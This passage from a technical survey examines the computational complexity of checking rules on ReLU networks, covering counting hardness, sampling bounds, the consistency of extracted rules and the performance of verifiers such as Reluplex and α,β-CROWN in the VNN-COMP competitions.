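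The conclusion "at most ½" removes this oddity. The network is continuous, so if its output exceeds ½ at one point of the cube, it also exceeds ½ on a small region of positive volume around that point. The rule therefore holds everywhere exactly when the fraction of inputs that violate it is 0. Computing this fraction exactly also settles whether the rule holds, so it is at least as hard as checking the rule.

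The failing fraction can still be extremely small. By Wurm's rounding argument, every input with a positive output rounds to a satisfying assignment. If a formula with $n$ variables has only one, all such inputs lie in one corner cube of side ½, which takes up $2^{-n}$ of the volume. For $n=50$, the chance that 3,000 random inputs include even one from this cube is at most

$$\frac{3000}{2^{50}}\approx 2.7\times 10^{-12},$$

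or less than 3 in a trillion. At a million inputs per second, it would take about 25 years to have an even chance of hitting the cube.

### Computing the exact fraction

Complexity theory has a class for counting problems, called #P (pronounced "sharp P"). An NP problem is to decide whether a certificate exists, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the certificates. For 3-SAT, this means counting the satisfying assignments. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that this counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P.

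Counting is probably much harder than deciding. Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to exact counts could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which includes NP, co-NP and $\Sigma_2^p$. Even for formulas with two literals per clause, whose satisfiability can be decided in polynomial time, counting the satisfying assignments is #P-complete.

The failing fraction of the 3-SAT network doesn't directly give the number of satisfying assignments, because the failing regions can differ in size from corner to corner. Steeper literal nodes make them almost equal:

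$$v_i=f\big(K(x_i-½)\big),\qquad \bar v_i=f\big(K(½-x_i)\big),\qquad K=n\,2^{n+2}.$$

Each literal node is now exactly 0 or 1 unless its input is within $1/K$ of ½. The network therefore outputs 1 on almost all of every corner cube that belongs to a satisfying assignment, and 0 on all the others. Let $s$ be the number of satisfying assignments and $F$ the fraction of the unit cube on which the rule "$N$ is at most ½" fails. The strips near ½ take away at most a share $2n/K=2^{-(n+1)}$ of each corner cube, so

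$$s-½\;\le\;2^nF\;\le\;s.$$

Rounding $2^nF$ up gives $s$. The weight $K$ is huge, but it takes only a little more than $n$ bits to write. Computing the exact failing fraction of a ReLU network is therefore #P-hard, even when the network has four hidden layers and the rule is just a box and a bound.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, introduced the counting version of neural network verification, in which the task is to count the inputs that violate a property. The violation rate is the share of all the inputs under consideration that do so. To make the count finite, they restrict the inputs to a grid, such as all numbers with two decimal places. Their proof that the problem is #P-complete reuses the gates from *Reluplex* and assumes that every input is 0 or 1, so each satisfying assignment gives exactly one violation. They suggest that the argument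 extends to finer grids, but if the grid includes ½, the same gates also count inputs that set variables to ½, which are not true-or-false assignments. Giving the nodes that represent literals a steep slope would avoid this.

They also built an exact counter. It uses a verifier to check whether the rule holds throughout a region or fails throughout it. If neither is true, the counter cuts the region in half and repeats the check on each half. On three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 nodes, the counter took between 196 and 234 minutes. On every network they tried with five or more inputs, it reached the 24-hour time limit.

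The exact fraction is hard to compute even for a network without hidden layers. Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, builds on a theorem by Dyer and Frieze from 1988: if a single linear inequality cuts the unit cube, computing the volume of the remaining part is #P-hard. Take the linear network $N=2x_1+3x_2$ and the rule "on the unit square, $N$ is at most 4". To see that it doesn't hold everywhere, it is enough to evaluate $N(1,1)=5$. The fraction on which it holds is

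$$\frac{4^2-(4-2)^2-(4-3)^2}{2\cdot 2\cdot 3}=\frac{11}{12}.$$

The numerator has one term for each set of weights with a sum below 4: the empty set, $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$. With $n$ inputs there can be almost $2^n$ such sets.

Approximating how often a rule fails is easier for linear networks than for ReLU networks. For one linear inequality on the unit cube, Gunluk, like Ando and Kijima before, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the volume to within any chosen percentage. For ReLU networks, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of violations even to within a constant factor, unless P = NP. An estimate within a factor of 2, or even 1,000, must be 0 when there are no violations and positive when there are some,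 so it would show whether the rule holds everywhere.

If the depth and the number of inputs are both fixed, the exact fraction is easy to compute, because the algorithm that lists the linear regions can also add up the volumes of the pieces where the rule fails.

### Does the rule fail on more than half of the inputs?

The class PP covers questions that compare a fraction with a threshold, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. PP contains both NP and co-NP, and its hardest problems are about as hard as exact counting, so comparing the fraction with a threshold may be no easier than computing it.

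To see why, take a formula $F$ with $n$ variables and a second formula $G$ that has exactly $t$ satisfying assignments. With one new variable $z$, the formula

$$(z\lor F)\land(\lnot z\lor G)$$

requires $F$ when $z$ is false and $G$ when $z$ is true. If $F$ has $s$ satisfying assignments, the combined formula has $s+t$, out of $2^{n+1}$ possible ones. At least half of the assignments satisfy it exactly when $s\ge 2^n-t$. Someone who can answer such questions can vary $t$ and find $s$ by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about $n$ questions.

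This argument fails for 3-SAT formulas, because $G$ generally needs long clauses. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, proved that one can decide in polynomial time whether at least half, or more than half, of all assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula. Many researchers had assumed this was hard. A clause with three different variables rules out an eighth of all assignments. If a formula contains six such clauses that share no variables, at most $(7/8)^6\approx 45\%$ of the assignments satisfy it, and the answer is "no". Otherwise, every clause contains at least one of a small set of variables, and the algorithm can exploit this structure.

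This result reveals an error in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, where Bournez and colleagues study counting for networks with three nodes per hidden layer. Their network has one input, which encodes a truth assignment in the digits 1 and 3. It processes the clauses one after another, storing a 0 for each satisfied clause and a 3 for each unsatisfied one, and then outputs the number of 3s. For an input that encodes an assignment, the output is therefore zero exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. This proves that counting the zeros among the $2^n$ inputs that encode assignments is #P-complete.

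Bournez and colleagues also state that deciding whether more than half of the valid codes are zeros is PP-complete. Their proof starts from the majority problem for 3-SAT, which they take to be PP-complete, but that problem is in P, so the reduction doesn't establish hardness. The theorem is still true, because the proof can start from formulas with clauses of any length, for which the majority problem is PP-complete. The network already reads all $n$ digits for each clause, so long clauses need no new gadget.

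For these narrow networks, Bournez and colleagues leave open whether the counting and majority results extend from valid codes to all inputs between 0 and 1. If the width may grow, the majority problem is PP-hard even with real inputs. The 3-SAT network with steep literal nodes also works for longer clauses, and the bounds on $2^nF$ imply that its rule fails on more than half of the unit cube exactly when more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula.

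### What a clean sample guarantees

These hardness results depend on tiny differences, such as whether a rule fails on exactly half of the cube or on slightly more. If a small error is acceptable, random sampling is enough.

Suppose that the rule fails with probability $p$ on an input drawn from some distribution. Then $n$ independent draws all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is more than 0.1% and $n=3000$, this probability is below

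$$0.999^{3000}\approx 0.0497.$$

If a rule holds on 3,000 independent samples, then with 95% confidence it fails on at most 0.1% of the distribution they were drawn from. This means that a rule with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a rule that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the 0.1% limit, because that chance also depends on what proportion of the tested rules meet it.

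Since $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$, a failure rate of $p$ and an error probability of $\delta$ require at most

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

samples, rounded up. For $\delta=5\%$ this is about $3/p$. The size of the network and the number of inputs don't appear in the formula, and the test requires only running the network. In *Enumerating Safe Regions*, Marzari and colleagues use the same bound in a slightly different form, which they take from a 1942 result by Wilks. They draw $n$ inputs and note the smallest output. With confidence $1-R^n$, at least a fraction $R$ of all further inputs will have outputs no smaller than that.

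Testing many rules takes somewhat larger samples. If each of 100 bad rules has a 5% chance of passing, about five will probably pass. To be 95% confident in all the rules that pass, one can lower $\delta$ to 0.05% for each, which takes about 7,600 samples per rule.

If some samples do fail, the share of failures estimates $p$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. About 18,500 samples are enough for an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence. An error of at most a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.8 million, because the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. If none of 3,000 samples fail, that is enough to bound $p$ by 0.1% at the same confidence, with far fewer samples.

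The following table compares these tasks for rules that consist of a box and an upper bound on one output.

| Task | Linear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the rule holds everywhere | in P | co-NP-complete |
| Compute the exact failing fraction | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Estimate the failing fraction to within a factor of 2 | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence | about 18,500 samples | about 18,500 samples |

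In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari and colleagues use a more elaborate kind of sampling. Their algorithm cuts the region in two, keeps one part at random and repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough for the exact counter. After $s$ cuts, it multiplies the count by $2^s$. Each cut keeps any given violation with probability ½, so the result is correct on average, however uneven the cuts are. The algorithm produces 350 of these estimates, lowers each by about 1.4% and keeps the smallest. By Markov's inequality, the chance that all 350 are still too high is at most 1 in 128.

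They applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. One rule is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score. The rule fails for 34 of the networks. After four hours, the algorithm bounded the violation rate for one of them between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence in each bound. An engineer learns far more from this than from a single counterexample, but plain sampling would have been faster. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 13,000 random inputs give an interval of the same width with 99% confidence, and a network of this size can process them in well under a second.

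Some newer methods compute guaranteed bounds on the fraction of inputs that satisfy the rule. *BaB-prob* (2025) checks whether a property holds with probability at least $\eta$ under a given distribution, and divides the problem according to which ReLU nodes are active. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead divides the input space to find pieces that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Deciding whether the probability meets a threshold is PP-hard, so such methods can't be fast on every network unless P equals PP.

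### Rare, adversarial and shifted inputs

A failure rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures among a million applicants. Ruling out rarer failures takes proportionally more samples. A rate of one in a million requires about three million samples, and the corner cube of the 50-variable network requires more than $10^{15}$. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) also notes that its sampling method needs very large samples when violations are extremely rare.

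The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers, who search for failures instead of drawing inputs at random. For the 50-variable network, an attacker could read the formula off the weights and run a 3-SAT solver on it, which would find the satisfying corner almost at once. For a trained network, an attacker can start from an ordinary input and repeatedly change it in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the rule. Finding no failures in a random sample doesn't limit how often such a search succeeds.

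The input distribution can also change after the test. If no set of inputs is more than $c$ times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the failure rate grows by a factor of at most $c$. A bound of 0.1% becomes 0.2% for $c=2$, but a large $c$ makes the bound useless. For example, if the inputs to the 50-variable network with steep literal nodes now come only from the satisfying corner cube, $c$ is $2^{50}$, and a rule that failed on less than a quadrillionth of the inputs fails on almost all of them.

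Sampling from the wrong distribution can also make a network look worse than it is. Marzari and Marchesini tested recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on steering an agent through a grid without collisions. In the smallest grid, when they drew the memory's contents uniformly at random, the networks chose a bad action in 23.87% of cases. Most of those memories could never arise in use. Among memories that could arise, the rate was about 1.4%, and an exact computation gave 1.44%.

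Even with the right distribution, a sample is useful only if it meets the rule's condition. If 1% of a bank's applicants meet it, the tester needs about 300,000 applicants to get 3,000 useful samples. A condition such as "$x_1=0$" has zero volume, so uniform samples from the unit cube would never meet it, and the tester has to fix $x_1$ and sample only the other inputs. For a monotonicity rule, the tester has to choose a distribution over pairs of inputs, and the failure rate depends on that choice.

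## Can rules contradict each other, or determine a network completely?

Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if some ReLU network obeys all of them, and contradictory otherwise. A set is exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input, and defective otherwise. Neither property depends on a particular network. If rules extracted from a network contradict each other, the extraction algorithm has made a mistake. If they are consistent and exhaustive, they could replace the network.

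*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) uses "consistency" differently, as a measure of how well the predictions of extracted rules agree across different training sessions.

Wurm illustrates the definitions with networks that have one input and one output:

| Rules | Consistent? | Exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|
| If $x\le 0$, then $N=0$. If $x\ge 0$, then $N=0$. | yes | yes |
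| If $x\le 0$, then $N=0$. | yes | no, since $N(x)=0$ and $N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ both obey it |
| If $x\le 0$, then $N=0$. If $-1\le x\le 1$, then $N=1$. | no, they clash at $x=0$ | no, since $N(2)$ can be anything |
| If $x\le 0$, then $N=0$. If $x\ge -1$, then $N=1$. | no, they clash at $x=0$ | yes |

The last set is exhaustive because no input has more than one allowed output, although the inputs from −1 to 0 have none.

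Both questions are trivial for monotonicity rules. A constant network satisfies every such rule, because its output never decreases and its predicted class never changes, so any set of these rules is consistent. No set is exhaustive, because the constant networks with outputs 0 and 1 both satisfy it.

### Finding contradictions

For propositional rules, Wurm proves that deciding consistency is co-NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT. Two rules are enough:

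- For every input, $N=0$.
- If every $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and these values satisfy the formula, then $N=1$.

If the formula is satisfiable, the rules require both 0 and 1 as the output at a satisfying assignment, so they contradict each other. If it is unsatisfiable, no input meets the second rule's condition, and the constant function 0 is consistent with both rules. The hardness result also applies to oblique and MofN rules, because they include the propositional ones.

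This proof encodes the whole formula in a condition, but consistency can be easy to decide when the conditions are simpler. Suppose the network has one output, every condition is a list of non-strict inequalities joined by "and", and every conclusion is a closed interval. Then a set of rules is contradictory exactly when some input meets the conditions of two rules whose intervals don't overlap. Checking this takes one linear program for each pair of rules.

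To see why, suppose that no two rules clash. Then at any input, every two of the intervals that apply overlap, and intervals on a line that overlap in pairs all share a point. So every input has an allowed output, and we only need to choose these outputs so that they vary continuously. With two inputs, we can cut the plane into triangles that don't cross the boundary of any condition, choose an allowed output at each corner, and interpolate linearly in between. If a condition holds at a point inside a triangle, it also holds at the three corners, so the corner outputs lie in that rule's interval. The output at the point is a weighted average of the corner outputs, so it lies in the interval too. The same construction works with more inputs.

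Michael's selection theorem is a much more general result of this kind. *Continuous selections of multivalued mappings* (Repovš and Semenov, 2014) reports that the theorem is cited about ten times as often as any other theorem on such choices.

Strict inequalities allow a subtler contradiction. The rules "if $x<0$, then $N=0$" and "if $x>0$, then $N=1$" never apply to the same input, but no ReLU network obeys both, because its output can't jump at 0. Wurm shows that a set of rules is consistent if there are gaps between the regions that the conditions describe and no conclusion is impossible. In that case, one can choose a constant output for each region and interpolate across the gaps.

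Both constructions produce a continuous piecewise linear function with rational coefficients, and every such function has a ReLU network that computes it. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs. A network with two hidden layers can therefore satisfy any consistent set of rules, though it may have to be very wide.

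### Finding gaps

Wurm's proof that exhaustiveness is co-NP-hard assigns a cube to every truth assignment, where $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1 if the $i$-th variable is false and between 1 and 2 if it is true. The rules require $N=0$ on the cube of every assignment that makes the formula false. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the rules do not constrain $N$ inside its cube, so the set of rules is defective.

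As printed, the proof has a gap. The cubes fill only the region where every $x_i$ is between 0 and 2, and the rules don't restrict the output anywhere else. The set of rules is therefore defective whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Adding the rule "if some $x_i$ is below 0 or above 2, then $N=0$" fixes this.

One can also drop the outer boundaries and write one rule for each clause. The clause $(a\lor b\lor\lnot c)$ is false when $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true, so its rule is

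$$x_1\le 1\ \text{ and }\ x_2\le 1\ \text{ and }\ x_3\ge 1\ \Rightarrow\ N=0.$$

Together, these rules cover the whole input space exactly when every assignment makes some clause false. For example, the eight possible clauses on three variables give eight rules that cover the whole space. Removing the rule for $(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor\lnot c)$ leaves the output unconstrained wherever all three inputs exceed 1, which corresponds to the assignment "true, true, true".

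This version uses only "and", so exhaustiveness is co-NP-hard even for the simple rules whose consistency is easy to decide. Exhaustiveness is also in co-NP. A certificate that a set of rules is not exhaustive lists which of the rules' inequalities hold for one input and two different allowed outputs, and a linear program confirms that such an input and outputs exist.

### Why a complete set of rules forces a constant network

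Wurm proved that if a finite set of propositional, oblique and MofN rules is both consistent and exhaustive, the only function that satisfies it is constant.

To prove this, suppose there are $k$ rules. At any input, some of their conditions hold and others don't, which gives at most $2^k$ combinations. The combination alone determines the allowed outputs, because the conclusions don't mention the input. Each combination that occurs allows at least one output because the set of rules is consistent, and at most one because it is exhaustive. The network therefore has at most $2^k$ different outputs. A ReLU network is continuous on the whole input space, so it can't jump between these values and must return the same output everywhere.

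Wurm's own proof is longer. It starts with a non-constant network $N$ that obeys the rules, and finds a small box on which $N$ is linear but not constant and on which each condition either holds everywhere or nowhere. It then shifts the inputs inside the box slightly before passing them to $N$. For instance, if $N(x)=x$ on the box from 0 to 1, the new network computes

$$N'(x)=x+\tfrac12\min(x,\,1-x)$$

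there and agrees with $N$ elsewhere. At $x=½$ it returns ¾ instead of ½. Inside the box, $N'$ returns only values that $N$ also returns there, so it obeys the same rules.

The longer proof establishes a slightly stronger result by showing that a second *function* obeys the rules. Wurm's definition of exhaustiveness counts the allowed outputs at each input separately, and the two notions can differ. For example, the rules "if $x<0$, then $N=0$" and "if $x>0$, then $N=0$" don't restrict the output at $x=0$, so the set is defective by the definition. Yet $N(0)$ must be $0$ by continuity, so only the zero function obeys both rules. Wurm's proof covers such sets, unlike the short proof.

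Wurm leaves open whether the theorem still holds when a set may also contain monotonicity rules. The answer depends on the other rules in the set. If they are propositional, the theorem still holds. The conclusions of propositional rules contain only finitely many bounds on the outputs. An increasing piecewise linear function can keep these bounds fixed while changing some values between them. Applying it to every output preserves all comparisons between outputs and the truth of every conclusion. A non-constant network takes a whole range of values, so the function can be chosen to change some of them.

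With oblique rules, the theorem fails. Consider networks with two inputs and three outputs. Total monotonicity rules with the matrices $(1\ \ 0)$, $(0\ \ 1)$ and $(1\ \ 1)$ force the outputs to have the form

$$N_1=f(x_1),\qquad N_2=g(x_2),\qquad N_3=h(x_1+x_2).$$

Suppose we add the oblique rule "for every input, $N_3=N_1+N_2$", and also require $N_1=N_2=0$ at $(0,0)$ and $N_1=1$ at $(1,0)$. Setting $x_2=0$ gives $h=f$, and setting $x_1=0$ gives $h=g$, so $f(a+b)=f(a)+f(b)$ for all $a$ and $b$. The only continuous functions with this property have the form $f(a)=ca$ for a constant $c$, and $f(1)=1$ gives $c=1$. The rules therefore completely determine the non-constant function $(x_1,\,x_2,\,x_1+x_2)$.

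### What rule lists can still do

The theorem on constant functions means that a finite list of ordinary rules can't exactly replace a network whose numerical output varies, even one as simple as $|x_1-x_2|$. There are several ways around this.

Rules can determine the output approximately. If the unit square is divided into 100 squares of side 0.1, $|x_1-x_2|$ varies by at most 0.2 on each, so 100 rules, one per square, can determine it to within 0.1 everywhere. As with checking box by box, the number of rules needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

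Rules can also describe a classifier exactly, because a predicted class may jump at a boundary. For example, two oblique rules determine the classes "far apart" ($|x_1-x_2|\ge ½$) and "close" at every input. No finite list of propositional rules can do this, because a finite collection of boxes has no slanted edge. The theorem fails for Boolean networks because their inputs are isolated points, and a truth table is a complete set of rules.

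We can also let the conclusions mention the input. Two such statements describe the distance network exactly: "if $x_1\ge x_2$, then $N=x_1-x_2$" and "if $x_1\le x_2$, then $N=x_2-x_1$". *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network equals a decision tree with a linear formula at each leaf. Finding and storing all the leaves is difficult because there can be exponentially many.

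### How large must an obeying network be?

Wurm proved that consistency is co-NP-hard but gave no upper bound on its complexity. A network that obeys a set of rules certifies that the set is consistent, and Wurm asked whether the smallest such network always has polynomial size. If so, consistency would be in $\Sigma_2^p$, because a set would be consistent exactly when *there is* a polynomial-size network that obeys the rules on *all* inputs.

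Problems that limit the network in advance do have this form. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) shows that it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete to decide whether a network built from a given supply of numbers can agree with a logic circuit on all inputs of 0 and 1, even if the network has at most four neurons. Limiting the network can also make an easy question hard. If each rule only prescribes the output at a single point, and the points are all different, some network obeys all the rules. But *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the layout is fixed, finding how well a network with one hidden layer can fit given points is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial has a real root.

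Without such a limit, known results from topology answer Wurm's question in the negative. Consider rules for a network with two inputs and two outputs:

- If the input is in the unit square, the output is on the edge of the unit square.
- If the input is on the left side of the square, so is the output, and likewise for the other three sides.

This set of rules is contradictory, even though every input has an allowed output. A function that satisfied the rules would map the whole square onto its edge while keeping each side in place, and no continuous function can do this. Dropping the rule for one of the four sides makes the set consistent, because a network can map the square onto the other three sides while keeping them in place.

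A more complicated shape $Y$, made of triangles, can take the place of the edge. Let a closed loop run along the sides of the triangles. One rule requires every input in the square to have its output in $Y$, and further rules make the outputs follow the loop as the input goes around the edge of the square. A network can obey these rules exactly when the loop can shrink to a point without leaving $Y$. No algorithm can decide this for every loop and shape, by a theorem of Boone and Novikov cited in *Extendability of continuous maps is undecidable* (Čadek, Krčál and colleagues, 2013). So no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary set of oblique rules is consistent, even for networks with two inputs and five outputs, since five coordinates are enough to hold any such $Y$.

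Three outputs are enough for undecidability if the number of inputs is larger. *Extendability of simplicial maps is undecidable* (Skopenkov, 2020) gives a short proof that no algorithm can decide whether a piecewise linear function can map a four-dimensional shape onto a sphere inside it while keeping every point of the sphere fixed. Rules can express this question in the same way, with the surface of a tetrahedron as the sphere.

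It follows that no computable function of the length of the rules bounds the size of the smallest network that obeys them. With such a bound, an algorithm could decide whether the rules are consistent by checking them against every network up to that size. Without one, trying networks one after another will eventually find a network that obeys a consistent set of rules, but the search may never end if the rules contradict each other.

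With a single output, consistency is decidable but still very hard. Gopalan, Kolaitis and colleagues, in *The Connectivity of Boolean Satisfiability*, studied whether one can get from one satisfying assignment $s$ of a formula to another, $t$, by changing one variable at a time and satisfying the formula at every step. They proved that for 3-SAT formulas this is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. Three rules express the question:

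- At $s$, $N=0$.
- At $t$, $N=1$.
- On every edge of the unit cube that joins two satisfying assignments, $N$ is 0 or 1.

For the formula $(a\lor b)$, a path runs from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ through $(1,1)$. The output would have to change from 0 to 1 along this path without taking any value in between, so the rules are contradictory. Adding the clause $(\lnot a\lor\lnot b)$ removes $(1,1)$, which breaks the path and makes the rules consistent. In general, the rules are consistent exactly when no path joins $s$ and $t$, so checking consistency is PSPACE-hard.

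Polynomial memory is also enough when the network has one output. The inequalities in the rules cut the input space into cells, and on each cell the allowed outputs form a fixed list of separate intervals. A continuous function must stay within one interval on each cell, and the intervals it uses in neighbouring cells must fit together. Since the intervals lie on a line, each restriction has the form "if the output is above this gap in one cell, it is above that gap in the neighbouring cell". A set of rules is contradictory exactly when some cell has no allowed output or a chain of these restrictions forces the output above every allowed interval. The chain may be exponentially long, but an algorithm can search for it without storing the whole chain.

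Deciding whether a set of rules for one output is consistent is therefore PSPACE-complete. If every consistent set for one output had a polynomial-size network that obeys it, PSPACE would equal $\Sigma_2^p$, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

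## What do these results mean for checking rules on real networks?

Wurm's theorem is about the hardest networks and rules, which may have little in common with the ones people need to check. Programs have checked rules about trained networks since the 1990s, and the best ones now settle most of the cases researchers give them, often within minutes. How hard a case is depends largely on how many ReLU nodes can switch between active and inactive inside the rule's region, and a network's size alone doesn't determine that number.

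### Rules checked before 2025

In *Extracting Provably Correct Rules from Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), Sebastian Thrun proposed rules and then tested each one against the network. The test, called validity interval analysis, starts by assuming that a counterexample exists. It gives every node an interval of possible values and narrows the intervals by working forwards from the input and backwards from the output. If an interval becomes empty, there is no counterexample and the rule holds.

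Thrun's networks had sigmoid nodes, but the idea also works for the distance network $N=|x_1-x_2|$. To test the rule "on the unit square, $N$ is below 1.5", we assume $N\ge 1.5$. The two hidden values sum to $N$ and each is at most 1, so each must be at least ½. That requires both $x_1-x_2\ge ½$ and $x_2-x_1\ge ½$, which is impossible, so the rule holds. If no interval becomes empty, the rule may be true or false, because separate intervals don't capture how the nodes' values depend on each other.

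Katz and colleagues also wrote a program called Reluplex, and in 2017 they tested it on the 45 collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu. Each has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers, and one output for each of five pieces of advice. One of the ten properties is that the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 if

- the other aircraft is at least about 55,948 feet away,
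- it flies at no more than 60 feet per second, and
- one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more.

This is a propositional rule about a large region, since both angles can take any value. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the networks in about 110 hours altogether and timed out on the other four. Checking another property took about 50 hours for a single network, and Reluplex never finished checking one property.

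Thrun extracted rules and proved them in the same procedure, which Wurm overlooks in a remark about knowing of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. The remark describes Reluplex more fairly, because the ACAS Xu properties came from engineers' expectations of the system and not from a rule-extraction algorithm. But a program built for ACAS Xu can check extracted rules too, since checking a rule doesn't depend on where it came from. Neither Thrun nor Katz and colleagues asked how hard it is to check MofN or monotonicity rules.

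### How a complete verifier searches

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the rule holds. Reluplex is complete, unlike Thrun's method. Since 300 ReLU nodes have $2^{300}$ conceivable activation patterns, a complete verifier can't check them one by one. Most complete verifiers use a form of branch-and-bound. They compute bounds on every node, discard the patterns that the bounds exclude, and split the problem into cases only at nodes that could still be either active or inactive.

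Here is a network with two inputs and five ReLU nodes:

$$\begin{aligned}
&h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-2),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\\
&g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_3),\quad g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_3-2),\quad N=g_1+g_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The rule to check is "on the unit square, $N$ is at least 1". The verifier first computes the range of each weighted sum, one layer at a time:

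| Node | Smallest sum | Largest sum | State on the unit square |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 3 | active |
| $h_2$ | −3 | −1 | inactive |
| $h_3$ | −1 | 1 | undecided |
| $g_1$ | 0 | 3 | active |
| $g_2$ | −2 | −1 | inactive |

The bounds determine whether four of the five nodes are active, so only two of the 32 conceivable activation patterns remain. With those four fixed, the network computes $N=x_1+x_2+1-h_3$. Since $h_1$ is at least 1 and $h_3$ is at most 1, $N$ is at least 0, which isn't enough to prove the rule.

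A tighter bound uses the fact that $h_3$ depends on the inputs. If the weighted sum $s$ of an undecided node lies between $L<0$ and $U>0$, the graph of ReLU stays below the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)\le\frac{U(s-L)}{U-L}.$$

Here this gives $h_3\le(x_1-x_2+1)/2$, and therefore $N\ge ½+½x_1+\tfrac32x_2\ge ½$. This would prove the rule "$N$ is at least ½" without any splitting. To prove that $N$ is at least 1, the verifier splits on $h_3$:

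- If $h_3$ is active, then $N=1+2x_2$, which is at least 1.
- If $h_3$ is inactive, then $N=1+x_1+x_2$, which is also at least 1.

In a larger network, each split tightens the bounds on later nodes and may determine whether some of them are active or inactive. The verifier stops exploring a branch once the bounds prove that the rule holds there or the branch's conditions contradict each other. It ends the whole search if it finds a counterexample.

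Within 0.1 of $(0.8,\,0.2)$, $h_3$ is always active as well, so the verifier doesn't need to split. But in Wurm's 3-SAT network, $2x_i-1$ ranges from −1 to 1 on the unit cube for every variable, so the bounds leave them all undecided.

The ACAS Xu networks are much closer to the small example. For the rule about distant aircraft, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits in total on the 41 networks it settled, far fewer than $2^{300}$.

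### What verifiers can solve now

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. An instance is one network with one property and a time limit. The networks ranged from 275 parameters to 138 million, and not all were pure ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds like the one for $h_3$. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

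The verifiers did better on rules about large regions than on rules about small changes to a single image. The table combines the 2026 results with those in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Networks | Inputs | Region | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (2026) | 5 | ranges of distances, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
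| Safety certificates for control systems (2026) | 2–6 | the whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks (2025) | 2 | the square from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers (2026) | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier (2025) | 9,408 | small changes to one image | 175 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained for robustness (2026) | thousands | small changes to one image | 38 of 60 |

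In 2026, three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within a limit of about two minutes per instance. The networks with large regions have at most six inputs, while the image classifiers have thousands, and every pixel can change at once.

The table exaggerates the contrast, however, because the organisers of the image benchmarks left out easy cases. The CIFAR-100 set excludes images for which a simple bound proves robustness. For the classifiers trained for robustness, Konstantin Kaulen chose many hard cases, and α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve three in ten of the chosen cases within 1,000 seconds. It had timed out on only 2,994 (5%) of the 60,000 cases he chose from. Some of the 60,000 needed no search, because the network misclassified the original image.

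The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, had 18 properties to check in 2025, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. Some allowed only a single pixel to change, which meant that few nodes could switch.

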